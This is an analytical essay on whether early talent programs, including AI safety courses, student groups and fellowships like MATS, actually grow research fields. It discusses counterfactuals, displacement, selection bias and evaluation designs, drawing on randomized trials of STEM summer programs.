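# Do early talent programs grow research fields? The evidence and the case of AI safety

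## What are early talent programs, and when would they count as growing a field?

An early talent program is an organised attempt to draw people into a field before college, during it or in the first years of a career. Examples include classroom visits by working scientists, summer schools, student societies, introductory courses and paid research placements. Such programs have existed in the sciences for decades, usually because people worried about a shortage of scientists or about who gets to become one. People in AI safety, a much younger field, have adopted them enthusiastically and, lately, with a great deal of funding.

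AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Most of it concerns general-purpose AI, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Some risks from these systems have already caused documented harm, while others are uncertain but could be severe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sorts technical research into four areas: assessing a system's risks, building it to meet its specification, monitoring it and intervening once it runs, and preparing society for failures and misuse. Alignment, the technical core of the field, is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Casper and Mindermann also judge that investment in making AI more capable continues to outpace work on making it safe, and people who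 want the field to grow usually start from that judgement.

Field-building is work that enlarges or strengthens a research field, as distinct from doing research in it. Gertler (2026), in *Building the field of AI safety*, a career review for the advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes it as developing talent and creating infrastructure. Some funders call it capacity building. Bergal (2026), who makes grants at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), sets out the standard argument for it in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. A researcher can almost double their lifetime contribution by spending a little time bringing one equally talented friend into the field for life. Bergal acknowledges that the gain depends on how good the researcher's direct work would have been, how readily talented people change course, and whether the friend was already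 going to join the field.

A lot of spending now depends on that last point. Bergal's capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts the organisation's commitments across technical AI safety, security and field-building at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected for 2026. The number of trainees has grown too. MATS, a nonprofit that runs one of the best-known research fellowships, counts 631 alumni and moved to three cohorts a year in 2026. In *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, Kairos and Constellation (2026) estimated that about twenty research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, for a field with a few thousand researchers.

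### The main kinds of program

Programs differ mostly in the age of their participants and the hours they require. School visits take the least time. Since 2014, the L'Oréal Foundation's "For Girls in Science" program has sent women scientists into French high schools for one-hour visits. The visitor shows two short videos, talks about science careers and stereotypes, and describes her own path. *How Effective are Female Role Models in Steering Girls towards STEM?* (Breda, Grenet and colleagues, 2023) evaluated these visits in the Paris region.

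A summer school lasts days or weeks and usually admits teenagers by application. ESPR, the European Summer Program on Rationality, teaches reasoning and related subjects to students of about high-school age. Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, attended at 17 or 18. He told Bergal that it gave him ideas about ambition and clear thinking, and connections to people in the community around AI safety.

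University groups are looser and run for years. Before Harvard had a formal AI safety group, seven to ten students met weekly in a dining hall to talk about catastrophic risks, according to Bergal's account of Gabriel Wu's career. The formal group that followed ran a reading course and held retreats with professional researchers. Wu went on to direct it and now works on alignment at OpenAI. Such groups have multiplied with outside help. Kairos, a nonprofit that funds and mentors student organisers, went from supporting 15 a semester to more than 100.

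Online courses reach far more people at much lower intensity. BlueDot Impact began in 2021 as reading groups in Cambridge and now offers free courses taken in small cohorts. It has trained more than 10,000 people, according to its *About us* page. A course takes 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or spread over several. Bootcamps come next in intensity. ML4Good, for instance, looks for applicants who have already taken a first step, such as a BlueDot course or a university group, and want to reach a fellowship or a job sooner.

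Research fellowships with mentors are the most demanding kind of program. A MATS fellow spends twelve weeks, mainly in Berkeley or London, on a project under an established researcher, and receives a stipend of $6,400 a month, housing, meals and a computing budget. There are similar fellowships in AI policy. GovAI, which researches AI governance, took a record 74 people into its full-time three-month fellowship in 2025.

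People often go through several of these programs in turn. Kairos and Constellation describe a common route for researchers that starts with a BlueDot course, continues through ARENA (a technical bootcamp), SPAR (a remote mentoring program that Kairos runs) and MATS, and ends in a junior research post.

### From a program to a larger field

For an early talent program to grow a field, some of the people it exposes to the subject must become interested, train, get a post, stay in the work and eventually do something useful. Losses at each stage multiply. If half the people at each stage went on to the next, a rate invented for illustration, about 3 in every 100 people exposed would end up doing useful work. A program for 15-year-olds can therefore succeed at what it sets out to do and still add almost nobody to the field.

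Exposure fails when it comes at the wrong time or repeats what people already know. Breda and colleagues found that the L'Oréal visits had no detectable effect on whether grade 10 students chose the science track. In grade 12, similar visits raised the share of girls who enrolled in selective science and engineering programs by 3.1 percentage points. Girls already made up 47% of the science track that follows grade 10, so there was a smaller gender gap to close in grade 10.

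Exposure also does not always produce interest. The French visits improved students' picture of scientific jobs but did not measurably change their reported taste for science subjects. A bad introduction can even push people away. Gertler thinks this is rare, but warns that the most capable people may be the easiest to discourage, since they often have high standards and good alternatives.

Training can fail by teaching little to people who were already good, a real possibility where admission is very selective. It can also prepare people for the wrong posts. Kairos and Constellation counted about seven fellowships for people not headed for research, together offering around 300 places a year, but the senior staff they consulted said the hardest posts to fill were those for managing programs and running or starting organisations. Both organisations were launching a program for such people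 at the time, so they had an interest in this diagnosis. Still, it suggests that entry can fail because well-trained graduates may have to compete with many others for the same posts.

It is hard to judge whether participants stay in a field because people can leave and later return. Rachel Weinberg took a semester off university to study AI safety, decided against research, worked in web development, and later founded The Curve, a conference on AI. A count of alumni taken while she was a web developer would have listed her as having left the field.

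The quality of the work also matters. Nanda calls an early internship in AI safety theory "kind of useless" in its impact, though it was part of the year of internships that led to a research career. Other people may do harm, and Gertler lists some who do a promising job badly or alienate potential allies. Gertler also notes that some critics think the whole field has done harm, for example by drawing attention to AI's economic potential and so speeding its progress. Anyone who holds that view would see no benefit in a larger field.

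A fellowship late in this sequence has fewer stages left at which to lose people, but its participants have also cleared most of the stages before they arrive. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in AI safety or security. A high placement rate (the share of alumni who later work in the field) could result from the fellowship changing many careers, but also from it choosing people who would have worked in the field anyway. Selection bias is the part of the gap between participants and everyone else that existed before the program began.

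### Two conditions for growth

A program makes a field larger by one person only if that person would not have entered the field without it and the post they fill would not otherwise have gone to someone equally good. The first condition is about the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same person had the program not existed. If the second condition fails, the result is displacement, in which the graduate takes a job that an equally good candidate would have had.

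The two conditions combine in a simple way. Let *p₁* be the chance that a participant ends up working in the field after the program, *p₀* the chance that the same person would have done so without it, and *d* the chance that the post would otherwise have gone to someone equally good. The expected growth from that participant is

(*p₁* − *p₀*) × (1 − *d*).

Suppose a fellowship raises each fellow's chance of working in the field from 70% to 80%, and each fellow who gets a job there has a 50% chance of displacing an equally capable person from the field. Each fellow then adds 0.05 researchers on average, so the program needs twenty fellows to add one, though it can truthfully report that sixteen of the twenty found jobs in the field.

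Advocates of field-building do reason about *p₀*. 80,000 Hours says that nearly 1,000 people who have taken BlueDot courses now hold full-time AI safety roles, and argues that even if the courses made each of them only around 10% more likely to join, BlueDot would be responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The 10% is meant as a cautious assumption, and nobody measured it. The calculation also leaves out displacement. If equally good people would otherwise have filled half of those posts, the figure falls to about 50, which might still be an excellent return for a small organisation.

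The size of *d* depends on the post, and the two available descriptions of the job market disagree. Gertler writes that some AI safety jobs draw hundreds of applicants but few of those applicants have what employers want, so the gap between the best candidate and the runner-up is often large, and some posts, particularly senior ones, are hard to fill at all. That would make displacement a minor worry. Kairos and Constellation, drawing on anecdotes from organisations they know, say that research openings often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while openings outside research often attract five or fewer. If so, a fellowship that produces one more competent junior researcher probably adds less than one that produces a competent manager. The runner-up may also be less than "equally good", and if they would have done three quarters as much as the person hired, the field gains the remaining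 quarter.

Some graduates create new posts instead of competing for existing ones. Marius Hobbhahn founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, after a MATS fellowship, and told Bergal that the organisation "definitely wouldn't exist" otherwise. If he is right, nobody else could have filled Apollo's posts without the fellowship, because the posts would not have existed. Apollo may still have displaced other work, since the money that funded it might have funded another organisation, but this is less of a concern when funders have more money than good proposals to spend it on.

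Counting gets harder when one person passes through several programs. Adam Kaufman joined the Harvard group's reading course, met the head of the research organisation Redwood Research at a retreat, did MATS at Redwood and then took a job there. The student group, MATS and the retreat's organisers could each list Kaufman as a success. But the field gained at most one researcher, so adding up the programs' reported totals will overstate how many people they brought in together.

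### Speed, matching and screening

A program that fails both conditions may still be worth funding if it brings people into the field sooner. Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, credits a career grant and the GovAI fellowship with making him useful much faster, but adds, "I probably would've eventually found my way into AI governance work regardless." Bringing someone in a year early adds one year of work to the field, which is a small fraction of a thirty-year career. But if you expect the next five years to be the decisive period for AI, that year is a fifth of all the work the person could contribute in time.

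Better matching changes who does what without changing the number of people in the field. A researcher who moves from a badly suited project to a well suited one may produce far more. MATS makes offers through a matching process in which mentors rank applicants and applicants rank the research groups they would like to join. Kairos and Constellation say that outside such programs, people find positions through personal networks and ad hoc referrals, which miss promising candidates. Kairos is piloting a shared database of program participants and job applicants to improve on this.

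Even if a fellowship taught its fellows nothing, it would help employers by screening candidates. MATS applicants take a 20-minute reasoning test, and those who reach the practical test for empirical research spend three to five hours on a coding assessment. Mentors often add interviews and work tests before admitting anyone. A mentor then watches the fellow work for three months. This information is valuable to an organisation that cannot easily judge a 23-year-old with no publications. It can lead to growth if the employer would otherwise have left the post empty, but perhaps more often it changes which of several able people gets hired.

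These benefits are hard to tell apart from growth in participants' own accounts. When Bergal's team surveyed 329 people in 2023 who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, 60% named a program or organisation that the team funded among the four most important influences on their careers. University groups came up most often, at 25%. Bergal cautions that the team recruited respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that do capacity building, and that people may have had the funder in mind when they answered. Even in a perfect sample, people could name a program as an important influence when they would have entered the field without it. Hazell, for example, calls the grant and the fellowship "very important inputs" to his career but thinks he would have entered the field anyway.

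## How can a program's effect be told apart from the selection of its participants?

Julian Hazell can say how he thinks his career would have gone without a grant and a fellowship, but nobody can observe it. Anyone who evaluates an early talent program has the same problem, and can only use other people's careers to estimate how participants would have done without the program.

Statisticians usually set the problem out in terms of potential outcomes. For each applicant, let *Y*(1) be 1 if the person would work in the field some years after attending the program, and 0 if not. Let *Y*(0) record the same thing for a world in which the person did not attend. The program's effect on that person is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0), but only one of those two worlds ever comes about. Let *Z* be 1 for applicants who got in and 0 for applicants who did not, suppose for now that everyone admitted attends, and write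 E for an average. The gap between the two groups then splits into two parts, as in the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023):

E[*Y*(1) | *Z*=1] − E[*Y*(0) | *Z*=0] = {E[*Y*(1) | *Z*=1] − E[*Y*(0) | *Z*=1]} + {E[*Y*(0) | *Z*=1] − E[*Y*(0) | *Z*=0]}

or, in words,

observed gap = effect on participants + selection bias.

This equation holds because the right-hand side only subtracts E[*Y*(0) | *Z*=1] and adds it back. The effect on participants is the average of *p₁* − *p₀*, the first factor in the formula for a field's growth. Selection bias is the difference in average outcomes that the two groups would have had without the program.

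Suppose that 80% of the people a fellowship admits later work in the field, compared with 60% of those it rejects, and that 70% of those admitted would have done so without the fellowship. Of the observed gap of 20 percentage points, the fellowship's effect is 80 − 70 = 10 points and selection bias is the other 70 − 60 = 10. An evaluator can observe the first two figures but not the third. If 80% of those admitted would have worked in the field anyway, the fellowship would have had no effect, but the evaluator would see the same data.

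Selection bias can also make a program look less effective than it is. In a Lanarkshire experiment meant to measure how a daily ration of milk affected schoolchildren's health, some schools gave the milk to the children who seemed to need it most, which biased the comparison against milk. A similar comparison could understate the effect of an outreach program for students with few other routes into science. It would probably overstate the effect of competitive fellowships, which look for people who are already able and motivated.

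### Placement rates and alumni's own estimates

Treating a placement rate as a program's effect assumes that none of the participants would have entered the field otherwise. If some would have, the rate overstates the effect. The rate is therefore an upper limit on the effect, but for a fellowship with a high placement rate, that limit rules out very little.

Asking alumni what they would have done without a program works only if people can judge this accurately, and evidence from employment programs suggests they often can't. In *Are Participants Good Evaluators?*, Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2021) compared participants' own assessments with the effects measured in randomized trials of three American employment programs. In two of the three, they found essentially no relationship between how much people thought a program had helped and how much it had helped people like them. In the third,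 Connecticut's Jobs First, they found a modest positive relationship, which they suspect came from a differently worded question.

The answers are not random, though. Using data from one of these trials, Smith, Whalley and Wilcox found in *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?* that participants rated a program higher when they had received more intensive services, were doing well afterwards, and had seen their situation improve since before the program. These are sensible clues for a layperson to use, but all three can be present when the program had no effect. A fellow who spent three months with an excellent mentor and now has a good job has all three, even if they would have had the same job anyway.

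Alumni can overestimate or underestimate how much a program helped them, so a funder can't correct their answers simply by marking them down. In *Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals?*, McKenzie (2018) surveyed entrants to a Nigerian business plan competition with prizes averaging $50,000. Winners overestimated how much the prize had helped their firms survive and grow. Losers were about right on how much a prize would have raised their chance of running a firm, but dramatically overestimated how much bigger it would have made the firm. In *A Firm of One's Own*, Brudevold-Newman, Honorati and colleagues (2023) studied a Nairobi program that trained young women and set them up in small franchise businesses. Participants tended to think they would have become entrepreneurs anyway, which fits hindsight bias, the tendency to see whatever happened as bound to happen. An alumna of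 a fellowship could reason the same way about her research career. Funders also can't safely use such answers to see who benefited most, because McKenzie found that they did not rank groups of participants correctly.

The wording of the question affects the answer. During Alabama's 2017 Senate election, a pollster asked voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct made them more or less likely to support the candidate Roy Moore, and 29% chose "more likely." In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2020) argue that many such respondents were reporting how much they liked Moore, not how much their opinion had changed. They instead asked people for their present opinion and then for the opinion they would have held without the information. Comparison with randomized experiments showed that this greatly reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Brudevold-Newman and colleagues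 also developed a new way of asking, which elicited beliefs close to the measured effects.

A program with no other way to measure its effect should ask alumni what they do now and then what they would be doing if it had rejected them, rather than whether it influenced them. I would still give the answers little weight, because imagining a different career over several years is harder than imagining a different opinion about a politician.

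### Comparing participants with similar people

Matching compares each participant's later career with that of a nonparticipant of the same age, education and experience, instead of relying on alumni to imagine their careers without the program. It assumes unconfoundedness, which means that among people with the same recorded traits, taking part is unrelated to how well they would have done without the program. It also needs overlap, meaning that every kind of participant has some counterpart outside the program. Researchers can check overlap in the data, but they cannot test unconfoundedness directly because it concerns traits nobody recorded.

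In 1986, Robert LaLonde tried the approach on a program whose effect was already known from a randomized trial. The National Supported Work program had given people with very poor job prospects up to a year of training, and the trial found that this raised yearly earnings by about $886 for men and $851 for women. LaLonde replaced the trial's control group with comparison groups from national surveys and adjusted for the differences with the standard methods of the time. Many of the resulting estimates were large and negative. Male participants had earned around $3,000 in 1975, before the training, while men in the two main comparison groups had earned $14,000 and $19,000, and the adjustments could not correct for that gap.

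Statisticians have much better methods now, and Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba came close to the experimental answer in 1999 by discarding survey respondents who did not resemble the participants. Imbens and Xu reanalyzed the same data in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (2024) and found that a range of modern methods gave similar estimates once they had ensured overlap between the groups. But the methods generally failed a placebo test, in which a researcher estimates the program's "effect" on something it could not have changed, such as earnings in the year before it began. A result other than zero suggests that the groups still differ in ways the data do not record. Agreement between methods is therefore only weak evidence that their estimates are right, since they may all be missing the same trait.

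For AI safety programs, the missing trait is prior concern about AI. Two computer science students may have the same grades and coding experience, but only one has spent a year worrying about AI and applied to a fellowship. Matching on grades leaves that difference in place, so it probably overstates the program's effect. An evaluator could run a placebo test here too, by checking whether participants had written more about AI safety, or taken more courses in it, than the matched students had before the program's applicants applied.

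Rejected applicants make a better comparison group because they also wanted to join. The best are near-miss applicants, who scored just below the admission cutoff. Comparing them with people admitted just above it assumes that both groups would have had similar careers without the program. When scores predict success, this comparison tends to overestimate the program's effect, because those admitted still scored a little higher. Some scores predict success better than others. McKenzie and Sansone (2019), in *Predicting entrepreneurial success is hard*, found that judges' scores in the Nigerian competition were uncorrelated with the businesses' survival, employment, sales or profits three years later. A practical coding test may well predict research ability better than a business plan predicts sales.

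Rejection can itself alter a career. If it discourages people from trying again, the gap between admitted and rejected applicants grows even though the program has not helped anyone. If rejected applicants join a similar program elsewhere, the gap shrinks and measures only what this program adds beyond the next best one. A funder may want to know that, but it doesn't show what would happen if no such programs existed. The comparison still takes little work, because programs already have the names and scores of the people they turned away, but a recent audit of 17 AI safety programs found none that had published one.

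### Regression discontinuity

A regression discontinuity design uses applicants' scores to remove the bias that remains in a near-miss comparison. In a hypothetical fellowship that admits everyone who scores 70 or more out of 100, the share of rejected applicants who later work in the field rises steadily from 40% at a score of 50 to 60% just below 70. Among admitted applicants, the share rises steadily from 70% at the cutoff to 85% at a score of 100. If applicants are evenly spread over the scores from 50 to 100, the gap between everyone admitted and everyone rejected is about 28 percentage points. Among applicants who scored within five points of the cutoff, the gap is about 14 percentage points. The regression discontinuity estimate is the jump at the cutoff, from 60% to 70%, which is 10 percentage points.

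The design assumes that nothing except admission changes abruptly at the cutoff. This assumption fails if staff raise favoured applicants' scores from 69 to 71, which would usually make the program look better than it is. The estimate also depends on fitting the right line on each side of the cutoff, because fitting a straight line to a curved trend can produce a false jump, up or down. Finally, the design needs a cutoff. MATS, where mentors and applicants rank each other, does not simply admit everyone above a single score, so an evaluator would need to study each mentor's ranking or find an earlier stage of selection with a clear pass mark.

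Even a perfect regression discontinuity study estimates a program's effect only for applicants near the cutoff. Owen and Varian (2018) give this limitation as a main reason to look for a better design in *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design*. If the cutoff is a score of 70, the applicants just above and below it are nearly alike, but everyone who scored 95 was admitted. To estimate what those high scorers would have done without the fellowship, an evaluator would have to extend the trend among rejected applicants across 25 points of the scale where no one was rejected.

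The effect on top scorers could be smaller than the effect at the cutoff, since they may be the most likely to enter the field without help, or larger, if the best applicants benefit most from a good mentor. The effect at the cutoff is approximately what a funder needs to know when deciding whether to pay for ten more places, because those places would go to applicants near the cutoff. It is much less useful for deciding whether the fellowship should exist.

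### Lotteries

In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets a place, so admission doesn't depend on ability, motivation or anything else about the applicants, recorded or not. Apart from chance differences, the two groups would have done equally well without the program, so there is no selection bias and the gap between their outcomes estimates the program's effect. A program with more suitable applicants than places can assign the places by lottery without turning away more people than it otherwise would. In Nairobi, 905 eligible women applied, more than the franchise program could take, and a lottery assigned 40% of them to the program, 20% to a cash grant and 40% to a control group.

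People who run selective programs object that a lottery would shut out some of their strongest applicants. A tie-breaker design partly meets this objection by admitting the top applicants outright, rejecting the weakest, and drawing lots for those in the middle. The Nigerian competition worked roughly like this. According to the American Economic Association, it gave prizes to the highest scorers nationally and then regionally, and chose further winners at random from the remaining pool. *Kernel regression analysis of tie-breaker designs* (Kluger and Owen, 2021) shows that the design has a clear statistical advantage over regression discontinuity for estimating an average effect, even without the assumption that outcomes follow straight lines. The lottery alone still cannot establish how a program affects the people it admits outright.

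Even a randomized trial can overstate how much a program grows a small field, because participants may take jobs that rejected applicants would otherwise have filled. Suppose two equally good applicants enter a lottery for one fellowship place, and the winner later beats the loser to the only vacancy at a research organisation. In a trial made up of such pairs, every winner and no loser would work in the field, an effect of 100 percentage points. Yet the field would be no larger, because the losers would have filled those posts without the program.

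### Offers, missing people and stated interest

Not everyone who wins a place takes it. Only 61% of the Nairobi women assigned to the franchise program attended even one day of training. Researchers still compare everyone who was offered a place with everyone who was not, which gives the average effect of an offer, known as the intention-to-treat effect. Comparing only the women who attended with the whole control group would bring back selection bias, because those women may have been keener or had fewer obligations at home.

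In the sixth year after the program, women offered a place were 12 percentage points more likely to be self-employed, a difference that measures the effect of offering places. If the offer did nothing for women who never attended, the effect of attending on those who did was about 12 ÷ 0.61, or 20 points.

Loss to follow-up can bias the results of even a well-run lottery. People who got a place have more reason to answer a program's surveys, and alumni who left the field may be embarrassed to answer. In a trial of science summer programs for American high-school students, 85 to 90% of those with a place responded to the first long survey, compared with 65% of the control group. *STEM Summer Programs for Underrepresented Youth Increase STEM Degrees* (Cohodes, Ho and Robles, 2022), which reports the trial, takes its main results from college records instead.

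Suppose each group has 100 people, and 90 of the treated and 65 of the controls reply to the survey. Of those who reply, 63 of the treated (70%) and 39 of the controls (60%) work in the field, an apparent effect of 10 points. The true difference could be anywhere from −11 to +34 points, depending on how many of the people who didn't reply work in the field. The extremes are unlikely, but the survey can't rule them out. Brudevold-Newman and colleagues lost fewer than 10% of their sample at each follow-up over six years, so high response rates are achievable. Public career profiles and publication lists would also help in AI safety, though they are likely to miss people in government or at secretive companies.

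Programs for young people often cannot wait to see which careers participants choose, so they ask about interest instead. It is easy to say that you might like to be a scientist, and participants who enjoyed a week-long program may say so out of politeness. Interest also has to last through years of study and competition. Cohodes and colleagues cite research finding that American students from underrepresented minorities enter college planning to major in science and technical subjects at about the same rate as their white peers, but are more likely to switch subject or drop out. A survey of students' plans in the first week of college would not have detected this difference.

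Stated interest can also understate a program's effect. The French classroom visits changed what some grade 12 girls enrolled in but not students' reported taste for science.

### How many people a study needs

Even a well-designed study can be too small to find anything. Researchers conventionally plan for 5% significance, which means a one-in-twenty chance of reporting an effect when there is none, and 80% power, which means a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of the expected size if it exists. For two equal groups in which shares *a* and *b* end up working in the field, the number needed in each is roughly

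*n* = 7.85 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] ÷ (*b* − *a*)²,

where 7.85 follows from the chosen significance and power. A rise from 50% to 70% gives 7.85 × 0.46 ÷ 0.04, or about 90 people per group. A rise from 50% to 60% takes about 385. The difference between the groups enters as a square, so an effect half as large needs roughly four times as many people.

Regression discontinuity needs more because high scores and admission go together. When applicants' scores spread evenly and half get in, the score alone accounts for three quarters of the variation in who is admitted. Only the remaining quarter helps to separate the effect of admission from the effect of being a stronger applicant, so the study needs four times as many people as a trial. Owen and Varian give this factor of 4 for evenly spread scores and 2.75 for bell-shaped ones. Applying both to the trial sizes gives these approximate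 totals:

| Rise in share working in the field | Trial, per group | Trial, total | Regression discontinuity, bell-shaped scores | Regression discontinuity, evenly spread scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 70% | 90 | 180 | 500 | 720 |
| 50% to 60% | 385 | 770 | 2,120 | 3,080 |
| 70% to 80% | 290 | 580 | 1,600 | 2,320 |
| 50% to 55% | 1,560 | 3,120 | 8,600 | 12,500 |

The regression discontinuity figures are optimistic because they assume that straight lines fit all the applicants and that half are admitted. A careful analyst would give little weight to people far from the cutoff, and fellowships rarely admit half of those who apply. A tie-breaker lottery recovers much of the lost efficiency. By Owen and Varian's formula, drawing lots for the middle half of evenly spread applicants makes the study 2.3 times as efficient as a pure cutoff, which reduces the required sample from 3,080 to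 about 1,330.

Few single cohorts are close to these sizes. GovAI's record intake of 74 in 2025 would be slightly too small to detect a rise from 50% to 70%, even with an equal number of randomly chosen controls. Following up extra rejected applicants helps up to a point, but a trial designed to detect a rise from 50% to 60% would still need about 190 participants even with an unlimited control group.

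Small studies are also easy to misread. With 30 people per group and an observed rise from 50% to 70%, the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about −4 to +44 percentage points. Somebody might report this as "no significant effect", although the result is equally compatible with a very successful program. Rare outcomes are even harder to detect. If a fellowship's main value comes from the one fellow in 300 who founds an important organisation, a trial would need thousands of people to detect it.

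Pooling is the most practical way to get a large enough sample. One program can combine several years, and several programs can combine their cohorts if they agree on an outcome, such as full-time work in AI safety two years after the admission decision. If each of twenty fellowships picked forty borderline applicants and drew lots for twenty places among them, there would be 400 people in each group. That is enough to detect a rise from 50% to 60% in the share who reach the outcome, and every fellowship could still choose the rest of its cohort. Near-miss studies could pool their data in the same way, with each applicant's score measured from their own program's cutoff.

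The comparison has to stay within each program, however, because pooling all applicants can create a gap even when no program has an effect. If one fellowship admits 50 of 100 lottery applicants and another admits 10 of 100, and 80% of the first's applicants and 40% of the second's enter the field regardless, then 73% of all admitted applicants and 54% of all rejected ones will work in the field. That 19-point gap is entirely selection bias. Organisers would also have to track individuals across programs, because someone who loses one lottery may win the next, and counting that person as an untreated control would hide part of the effect. A pooled estimate would also average over differences between programs. If half the fellowships raised the share entering the field by 20 points and the others did nothing, the estimate would be about 10 points, and identifying the effective fellowships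 would again take something like 90 people per group at each one.

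## Do programs for school students change what they go on to study?

The best evidence comes from *Diversifying the STEM Pipeline* (Cohodes, Ho and Robles, 2026), a randomized trial of American summer programs, which the *Journal of Human Resources* published online in April 2026. The trial followed applicants for six years after high school to see what degrees they earned.

An elite technical university in the northeastern United States ran three programs in the summers of 2014, 2015 and 2016, all for students about to start their last year of high school. Students in the first program lived on campus for six weeks, took a shortened version of the university's first-year curriculum, visited laboratories and companies, and got advice on applying to college. The second was a week on campus with an engineering project, tours, and sessions on admissions and financial aid. The third ran mostly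 online for six months, with engineering assignments, student mentors and a five-day visit to the university. Students paid only for their travel.

More than 2,000 people applied each year, and admissions staff narrowed the pool to about 700. Over the three years, 2,084 students entered the lotteries. Of these, 35% were Black, 43% were Hispanic, and about a quarter had no parent who had attended a four-year college. Their average score on standardized mathematics tests was two standard deviations above the national mean, about level with the 25th percentile of the university's first-year students.

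### A lottery in two steps

The university's outreach office would not accept a simple lottery. In *Investing in students early*, an interview by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomized trials, Robles explains that staff worried about a well-suited candidate getting nothing while a weaker one got a place. The university therefore ranked the applicants before the lottery. In 2015 and 2016 it randomly assigned the highest-ranked students to one of the three programs, so all of them got a place, and the others to either the online program or no program. The 2014 lottery followed the same principle, with three groups instead of two.

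As a result, no lottery directly compared a residential program with no program. The researchers had to estimate that effect in two steps, which *Residential versus Online?* (Cohodes, Ho and colleagues, 2024) reports separately. Among the highest-ranked applicants, an offer of a residential program raised the share who earned a STEM degree within six years by 9 percentage points compared with an offer of the online one. Among the others, an offer of the online program raised it by 3 points compared with no offer. Neither result is significant at the usual 5% level. Adding them gives 12 points, which is significant, but the sum is right only if the online program helped both groups equally. If it did nothing for the highest-ranked students, the residential programs raised their rate by 9 points, not 12.

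Cohodes and colleagues checked for this problem by comparing higher-ranked and lower-ranked students within each group, and found no consistent difference in how much they benefited. That is reassuring, but the samples were so small that the study could easily have missed a difference.

Their preferred method analyses all the students together and relies on much the same assumption. The September 2024 revision of the working paper gives these effects of being offered a place, in percentage points. An asterisk marks estimates significant at the 5% level.

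| Outcome | Control group | Six-week program | One-week program | Online program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entered any four-year college straight after school | 88% | +2.9 | +3.6 | +1.3 |
| Entered the host university | 6% | +16.7* | +5.9 | +3.8 |
| Entered any elite college, including the host | 48% | +16.6* | +13.4* | +9.2* |
| Earned a degree within six years | 77% | +2.5 | +8.8* | +4.0* |
| Earned a degree from an elite college | 43% | +11.5 | +14.8* | +9.4* |
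| Earned a STEM degree | 52% | +11.5 | +11.5* | +2.8 |

Within six years, 52% of the control group had earned a STEM degree, compared with 64% for the six-week and one-week programs and 55% for the online program. The 64% is the control group's share plus the estimated effect, not a count of participants. Among the highest-ranked applicants, about 60% of those offered a residential program earned a STEM degree, compared with 51% of those offered the online program.

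The residential estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on STEM degrees runs from about −1 to +24 points for the six-week program, from +1 to +22 for the one-week program, and from about −2 to +7 for the online program. The online program may have had a moderate effect that the trial could not detect, so saying that the residential programs worked and the online one didn't would overstate the contrast.

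Older summaries give different figures. J-PAL's *The Effects of STEM Summer Programs on College Major, Persistence, and Graduation*, for example, reports that the six-week program raised the share of students earning STEM degrees by 20 percentage points. That figure comes from an earlier draft, written when only two of the three cohorts had been out of school for five years.

### Changing subjects and staying in college

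The two residential programs seem to have produced the same increase in STEM degrees in different ways. The six-week program hardly changed how many students graduated, so most of its extra STEM graduates would otherwise have earned a degree in something else. The one-week program raised graduation by almost 9 percentage points, and students switching subjects account for only 2 or 3 points of its effect on STEM degrees. It mainly helped students who already meant to study science stay in college.

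Some of the six-week program's apparent effect on what students studied may come from gaps in the records. Colleges did not report a subject for 12 to 15% of graduates, whereas the host university always reported one. When the program led students to enroll at the host instead of another college, some subjects that would have gone unreported were recorded. Where a college reported only a bachelor of science degree, Cohodes and colleagues counted it as STEM. They also tried counting all the unknown subjects as STEM, and then none of them. The general finding held, but the size and significance of some estimates changed.

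Surveys did not find that either program made students more interested in science. At the end of the summer, 93% of students planned to major in a STEM subject, whether or not they had been offered a place. In college, about 83% of both groups still planned to, but the groups differed in how many carried out the plan.

### College applications as the main mechanism

The programs took place a few months before students applied to college and changed where they applied. Of the students offered a place in the six-week program, 78% applied to the host university, compared with 32% of the control group. The other two programs also more than doubled the application rate. Applications to other elite colleges rose less, because about 85% of the control students who answered the survey applied to at least one anyway.

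Elite colleges in the United States graduate most of the students they admit. The host university graduated 87% of its students within four years, compared with 56% of the control group. A summer program could therefore raise graduation rates by getting strong students into such colleges, even if it taught them nothing useful. To test this, Cohodes and colleagues assigned each student the graduation rate of the college they entered and calculated how much graduation should have risen from college choice alone. For the online program, the prediction almost exactly matched the actual rise in graduation within six years. The one-week program raised graduation more than predicted, and the six-week program raised it only about half as much as predicted.

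The choice of college explains STEM degrees less well. The same exercise, using the share of each college's degrees that were in STEM, predicts gains of about 7 percentage points for the six-week program, 1 for the one-week program and 2 for the online program. These predictions account for much of the estimated effects of the six-week and online programs, but fall far short for the one-week program. Participants in all three programs reported better study skills, which may have helped. Cohodes and colleagues say they cannot be sure why more participants completed STEM degrees.

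Six-week students got into the host university more often partly because more of them applied, and partly because those who applied had a better chance of admission. About 19% of the control students who applied there were admitted. If six-week students had applied at their actual rate of 78% but succeeded only as often as the control group, about 15% of them would have got in. Cohodes and colleagues estimate that about 27% did, 12 points more. The program may have made them stronger candidates, or having attended it may have impressed the admissions office. A comparison with control students who had attended some other STEM summer program still left a gap of about 10 points, so Cohodes and colleagues think the program's name probably played some part. For the other two programs, extra applications explain most of the gain.

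### Students already bound for elite universities

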